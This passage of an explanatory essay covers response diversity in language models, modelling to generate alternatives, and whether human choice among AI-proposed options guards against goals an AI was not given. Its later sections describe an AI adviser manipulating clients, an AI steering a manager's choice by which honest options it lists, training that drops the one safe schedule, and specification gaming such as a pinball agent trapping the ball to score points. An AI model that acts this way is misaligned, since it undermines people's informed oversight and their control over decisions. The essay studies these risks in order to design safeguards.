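*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,100 requests that have many good answers, 100 written by the researchers and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled ten answers to each request from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names would not count as different.

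| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Asked which car was the best to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints, while eight people gave eight different answers. It isn't obvious that a model should vary its answer here, since any one person would probably name the same car each time. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want.

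The usefulness score combines variety and quality. It gives no credit for copies and less credit for later answers, because a user may stop reading. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i, or zero if it repeats an earlier one, then

usefulness = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ, with p = 0.8.

If every answer has a quality of 8, ten copies of one answer score 1.8. The score rises to 3.2 if the second answer is new and the rest are copies, and to 8 if all ten differ. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the largest number of different answers but scored below GPT-4o, so its answers must have been worse. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would score.

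Different models can also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers to each. Each answer was converted into a list of numbers called an embedding, which lets a computer estimate how similar two texts are (1 is the most similar). The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Asking five models instead of one may therefore add less variety than expected.

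Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores are easy to misinterpret. The only reference point Jiang and colleagues give is that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues used many of the same answers to examine pairs that met one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea. But pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

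Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The models could also produce rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher, but many of these came from answers that listed several metaphors. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. People might often choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

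### What makes the answers more varied?

The most successful way to get more varied answers in NoveltyBench was to show the model its earlier answers and ask for a different one. With this method, three large models gave answers roughly as varied as those of eight people, and two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored higher than the people on usefulness. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly.

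This fits what happened with the first MGA methods. Sampling the same request ten times is like the random method for sewage plans, which didn't use the plans already found. Showing the model its earlier answers is closer to Hop, Skip, and Jump, which pushes each new plan away from the earlier ones. But the model doesn't solve anything exactly, so it may change only the easiest feature of an answer.

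Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers together. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for many answers performed about as well as verbalized sampling, or better. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with one plain prompt and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With another pair of prompts, asking for probabilities was slightly better.

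Other researchers have tried to change the model itself. Developers usually finish training a model by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes much of the lost variety to raters who prefer familiar text. The mathematics shows how a small preference can become a large one. According to *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), the standard training goal leads to a model that gives answer y with a probability proportional to

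π_ref(y) × exp(λr(y)),

where π_ref is the probability before this training, r is the reward and λ sets how strongly reward counts. Suppose a model gives a familiar answer 60% of the time and an equally useful unfamiliar one 40% of the time. If raters like the familiar answer a little more, so that λ times the difference in reward is 2, its share rises to about 92%.

The paper shows that the same formula also solves the problem of staying as close as possible to the original model while keeping the average reward above a threshold. Like MGA, this problem has a quality limit, but it doesn't require the answers to differ from one another. The limit also applies to the average, so an excellent answer can make up for a poor one, whereas in MGA every plan has to meet the limit.

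The paper proposes maximizing entropy under a quality constraint, where entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. This only partly addresses the first problem, because rewording the same idea also raises entropy. A model that chooses evenly among 100 wordings of one idea has an entropy of 4.6, while one that chooses evenly between two different ideas, each with one wording, has an entropy of 0.7.

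*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity bonus to the reward for accuracy. It argues that the bonus preserves the best policies because it changes every policy's total reward over a whole answer by the same amount. If so, the bonus can't make a varied policy score higher than an equally accurate repetitive one. It may help the program explore during training, but an MGA search has to change which plan scores best.

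Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved in current models. *PRISM* (October 2026) describes models whose answers concentrate on a few familiar types after this final training, and trains them to produce different correct solutions on demand in mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer in response to explicit markers. It notes that most evaluations test either diversity or quality, which makes it hard to tell how much a remedy reduces quality. Answers are comparatively easy to check in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong, but a plan for a town's power supply can't be graded that way.

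Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test quality either, but they showed that some remedies vary the wording more than the ideas. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the variety of the combined answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2 on one measure based on embeddings. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

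### What is harder than in a linear program?

Like the evolutionary algorithms used for MGA, a language model can't prove that its best answer so far is the best possible. Suppose that answer scores 8 out of 10 and the analyst keeps every answer within 10% of it, so the minimum score is 7.2. If somebody later finds an answer that scores 10, the minimum rises to 9 and every earlier answer falls below it. DOMiNO has the same weakness, because its first policy may not earn the highest possible reward.

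The scores are also doubtful. NoveltyBench used another AI model to judge quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, and found that AI judges agreed less with people on answers that were similar in quality and divided opinion. Those are often the cases where people would want alternatives, and a quality limit based on these judges could remove an answer that many people prefer.

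Researchers also have no standard way to measure how different two answers are. A plan in a linear program is already a list of numbers, though analysts still disagree about how to compare such lists. For texts, someone must first decide what to turn into numbers, and embeddings mix an answer's topic, style and ideas. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a user would benefit from a second answer, which is closer to what matters, but the result depends on the user. They trained a program on 1,000 labeled pairs to make this judgment. They report that it agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs, but they give the figure as 71% in an appendix.

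How a search measures difference affects what it finds. When Zahavy and colleagues rewarded differences in joint positions and speeds, their policies scored 1.21 on that measure and 2.14 on a measure the network had learned. When they rewarded the learned measure, the scores were 1.01 and 2.35. Each search outscored the other on the measure it rewarded, though neither did badly on the other measure.

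Proposals that read differently can also describe the same plan. A language model might offer the town a long-term contract with source X, a community partnership led by source X and a modernization program at source X, all of which could mean buying 100 units from X and none from Y. If the town has an optimization model, an analyst can translate each proposal into values of x and y, check that it works and costs no more than the limit, and see that all three are (100, 0). The analyst shouldn't discard the text, because the partnership might still matter to residents for reasons the optimization model leaves out. Without an optimization model, somebody has to read the proposals closely enough to notice that they would all fail together.

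Even if a hundred answers from a language model all rely on source X, the next one might not, and without an optimization model no solver can determine whether every answer must rely on it.

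## Does offering options protect against goals an AI system was not given?

People who give an AI system a goal, like planners who build an optimization model, can't write down everything that matters to them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both have to turn their intentions into rules that leave something out. Brill argued that a planning model may reject the best plan because of such omissions. With a powerful AI system, the bigger worry is that it will use up whatever its goal leaves out.

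### How optimization can sacrifice an omitted goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this question with a simple model of a person and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The person wants more of each of the world's L attributes, but a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

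Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's true value is the sum of these four numbers. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement.

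Suppose the site starts out diverse and friendly but earns little, and none of the four numbers can fall below zero:

| State of the site | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, then falls below where it started, while the stated objective keeps improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern whichever two attributes the designers chose.

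This happens because the system can always lower an omitted attribute to make room for more of an attribute in its objective. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This can be harmless. If the four numbers themselves could add up to at most 20, each unit of diversity lost would allow one more unit of revenue, and the true value would stay at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large when two conditions hold: every sufficiently extreme change is either impossible or bad overall, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the room it takes up, than the one before.

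If the website's designers accept a stated objective 1% below the optimum, they give up 0.14 of revenue and engagement and can gain 2.0 of diversity and well-being. With 10% slack, the best available site has a true value of 18.9. But the set also contains sites with no diversity or well-being, so someone still has to choose the right one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The system could leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has a list of what was omitted. Or people could watch the results and change the objective as they go. At the start, they should maximize revenue and engagement, because one more unit of revenue takes up much less room than one more unit of diversity. They should stop when all four numbers reach 5.

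The second remedy is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. The guarantee also assumes that people can see all four attributes and know which ones matter most at the moment. If the system can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

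### The case for letting people choose

If an AI system proposes plans instead of carrying them out, people can reject a plan before it does any damage, even for reasons they never gave the system. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations with as little idle time as possible. Nurses have always left gaps between operations to clean the rooms, but nobody told the system. A nurse who sees a schedule without gaps can reject it at once.

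She could also refuse a single proposal, but then the hospital would have no schedule. With several proposals, she may be able to choose one that keeps the gaps, and the designers learn what to add to the objective.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) includes offering options in a broader proposal for advanced AI. Drexler describes a world in which many AI systems provide bounded services, such as designing a machine or planning a project, and people decide what to do with the results. He argues that a system capable of making excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead, so people wouldn't have to give up control to benefit from it. Some decisions, as in missile defense or financial trading, must be made too quickly for people to choose among options. Long-term strategy usually leaves time to think, though, and a strategy that people approve in advance can still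 include very fast responses.

An AI adviser might manipulate people into accepting its advice. To prevent this, Drexler proposes changing what the system's designers reward. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client adopts it. An honest description gives it a 40% chance of adoption, and an exaggerated one gives it 80%. If the designers reward results, the honest description scores 4 on average and the exaggerated one scores 8. If they instead reward the value the plan would have if adopted, both score 10 and exaggeration has no advantage. Drexler warns that competition may undermine this approach, because developers who are paid according to demand for their systems' advice will profit from advice that appeals to people, even if it harms them.

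Drexler also suggests judging options by Pareto criteria, since people's goals can't always be reduced to one number. If a system applied these criteria strictly, the planners' problem would return, because the system would never list options that are inferior on the goals it knows about.

He doesn't claim that human choice is enough. He writes that even systems that give people what they think they want can have bad outcomes, and that avoiding harmful options depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. He also suggests that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and choose quickly by instinct. That may work if all the options are excellent, but it would be a poor way to catch a flaw that the system missed.

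### Experiments with AI-provided choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better when an AI system narrows their choices. 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a wildfire game on a 10-by-10 grid. At every step, the player put out one burning tile, and then the fire spread at random to some of the healthy tiles next to those still burning. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible.

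The researchers trained a neural network to score every possible move, and rescaled the scores so that the best move got 1 and the worst got 0. Players could choose only moves that scored within ε of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. With ε = 1 they could choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 they nearly always had to make the network's top-scoring move. ε is very similar to the slack in MGA, except that the network didn't search for moves that differed from one another.

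Players did best with ε at around 0.1, when they earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing without help and 2.31% higher than the network playing alone. The network was much better at the game than unaided people, but people still improved on it when they chose among its best moves. Straitouri and colleagues report that earlier systems produced similar results in classification, where a person picking a label from a short list was more accurate than either an unaided person or the program alone.

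Each of these tasks has a single known goal. A classification is right or wrong, and everybody in the wildfire game knew that the aim was to save tiles. The players could see the same map as the network, so they had no private information. The experiment therefore shows that people can correct some of an AI system's mistakes in pursuing a goal it was given, but it doesn't test whether they can protect a goal the system wasn't given.

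Narrowing the choices could even rule out the ones that would serve an omitted goal. Suppose one burning tile is next to a village that the network has no information about. The network scores that tile at 0.8, so with ε = 0.1 the player can't choose it. A larger ε would allow it, but the researchers found the best ε by measuring the game's reward, which wouldn't count the village.

A small change could make the game a direct test. The researchers could tell the players, but not the network, that some tiles contain houses, then compare lists of similar moves with lists of different ones. This would resemble the 1990 experiment on planning alternatives, with an AI system making the lists. Straitouri and colleagues call their task a toy game and say it is important to study other, real tasks.

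### Flaws that all the options share

Offering several options gives more protection when their flaws are independent, because the options are then less likely to all be bad. Suppose each of five schedules has a 30% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five are flawed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If one mistake causes the flaw in every schedule, the chance is still 30%.

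Even a partly shared risk makes it much more likely that all five schedules are flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mistake that ruins all of them. Otherwise, each has an independent 22% chance of a flaw, so the total risk for each schedule is still 30%. The chance that all five are flawed is now about 10%, or 41 times as high as if all flaws were independent.

If one AI system produces all the options for one objective, they will probably share flaws, because optimizing for that objective creates the same pressure in each option to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. On the website, every design within 10% of the best score on the stated objective has at most 6.2 points of diversity and well-being combined, compared with 14 at the start. No list of such designs, however varied, would include one that kept the community as it was. Adding the current situation to the list would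 at least make the loss visible.

Asking several AI systems may not help much, since their answers are often alike. Drexler proposes having other AI systems look for problems in a plan, and argues that such systems are unlikely to collude. But they could all miss the same flaw without colluding. If nobody told them about cleaning, they may all approve a schedule that leaves no gaps for it.

People must also notice the flaws. Suppose the flaws are independent and a reviewer picks at random among the schedules that look fine to her:

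| Chance that she notices a flaw | Chance that the schedule she accepts is flawed | Chance that she rejects everything: one option | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 15% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 0.2% |

The second column is the same whether there are one, five or fifty options. More options make it more likely that something acceptable is left, but they make an accepted schedule safer only if they also help the reviewer notice flaws.

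Offering options might protect against a goal the system was not given if some options meet that goal and others don't. A nurse may overlook that one schedule lacks gaps but notice when she sees it next to a schedule that has them. If this raises her chance of noticing from 50% to 90%, the risk falls from 17.6% to 4.1%. If all the schedules lack gaps, she has no such contrast to help her.

### Steering by what the list leaves out

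An AI system that makes the list can influence the choice even if it describes every option honestly. Suppose there are 100 workable schedules, and the system can predict how the hospital's manager would rank them. It can get her to choose the schedule she ranks 60th by listing it with four of the 40 she likes less. She still chooses freely among five real options. The system could get any schedule chosen this way except the four at the bottom of her ranking.

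Training could lead the system to do this even if nobody designed it to. Suppose its developers reward it for the average score of its options on the stated objective. Four schedules score 100, and a fifth scores 90 because it leaves time for cleaning. Replacing the fifth with another that scores 100 raises the average from 98 to 100, so training would tend to remove the only schedule that leaves time for cleaning. Drexler's rule of rewarding advice on the condition that people follow it wouldn't prevent this. The rule removes the reward for changing people's minds, but the stated objective is still incomplete.

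A required level of coverage, like the one ORACLE calculates for energy models, would make this kind of steering harder, but it needs an optimization model. A simpler safeguard is to let people ask for options with features they choose and have a different system search for those options, though this doesn't help with features nobody thinks to ask about.

### Extreme plans and quantilizers

Asking for the greatest difference creates its own problem, because difference is also an incomplete objective. MGA searches usually end at the edges of the near-optimal set. An AI system asked for very different hospital schedules might put every operation at night, or all the long ones on the same day.

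The strangest plans may also be the ones that look good only because of an error. Suppose 1,000 schedules have almost no idle time, and 10 of them are strange because they rely on a mistake in the model that lets a surgeon be in two rooms at once. If the system picks five schedules at random, there is about a 5% chance that the list includes a strange one. If it picks the five that differ most from one another, strange schedules could easily fill most of the list.

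Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers, which stay close to ordinary behavior. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of a known distribution of actions. It works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the schedules that human staff would write.
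2. Rank the actions by the stated objective.
3. Keep the top fraction q, for instance the top 10%.
4. Pick one of these at random, with the more common actions more likely to come up.

If people take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that action a does to omitted goals, and suppose it is never negative. The expected harm is then

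Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much expected harm as ordinary behavior, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much. Suppose 2% of the schedules that staff write have no gaps for cleaning. A system that minimizes idle time would probably always leave out the gaps. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would leave them out at most 20% of the time, even though nobody told it about cleaning.

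MGA's slack does not protect against goals an AI system was not given, because it admits every plan that scores well enough, however unusual. By contrast, a quantilizer is at most about 1/q times as likely as people are to choose an unusual plan.

The guarantee fails if ordinary actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it holds only when the omitted benefits have an upper limit, and that this limit affects the result. For example, suppose 90% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 10, and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 90. These cancel out, so ordinary behavior does no harm on average. But if the harmful actions score best on the stated objective, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will always choose one and do 90 units of harm, even though the guarantee would put the limit at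 ten times zero, which is zero.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed objective. In one, the objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program trained only on that objective leaned forward and fell over. In another, a program kept a pinball trapped between two bumpers to collect points forever. In all three tasks, the quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people, beat the programs that only maximized the objective. Compared with plain imitation of the recordings, one quantilizer did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee wasn't a guide to where quantilizers would be most useful.

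MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the distribution of ordinary actions and behave poorly in repeated games. The limit on harm also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, a harmful sequence could be 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as in ordinary behavior.

It also isn't obvious how to build a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model, such as a language model, after giving it suitable conditions. In a discussion on the research organization Forethought's newsletter, one researcher still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

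### Which omitted goals does each approach protect?

Human choice and quantilizers protect against different failures. A quantilizer can reduce a harm that nobody recognizes, provided ordinary behavior rarely causes it. But if the hospital has always given the worst shifts to the newest nurses, a quantilizer will probably do the same. A varied list might include a fairer schedule, and a nurse could choose it even though fairness was never part of the objective or the hospital's usual practice.

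| Approach | What it can protect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People choose among varied options | goals on which the options differ and that someone recognizes | all the options share a flaw, or nobody sees it |
| Quantilizer | goals that ordinary behavior rarely harms | ordinary behavior is harmful, or hidden benefits conceal its harms |
| Leaving omitted attributes unchanged | anything the system can identify and leave alone | nobody knows what to leave alone |
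| Updating the objective | goals whose decline people notice in time | the damage is fast or permanent |

A hospital could combine the first two by having a quantilizer draw five schedules and letting a person choose. Suppose each draw has the full 20% chance of leaving out the gaps. The chance that all five schedules lack gaps is then only 0.03%, so a nurse who knows what to look for will almost always find a safe one. But there is a 67% chance that at least one lacks gaps. A manager who simply picks the schedule with the least idle time could therefore choose one without gaps up to 67% of the time, which is worse than the 20% if the quantilizer chose alone.
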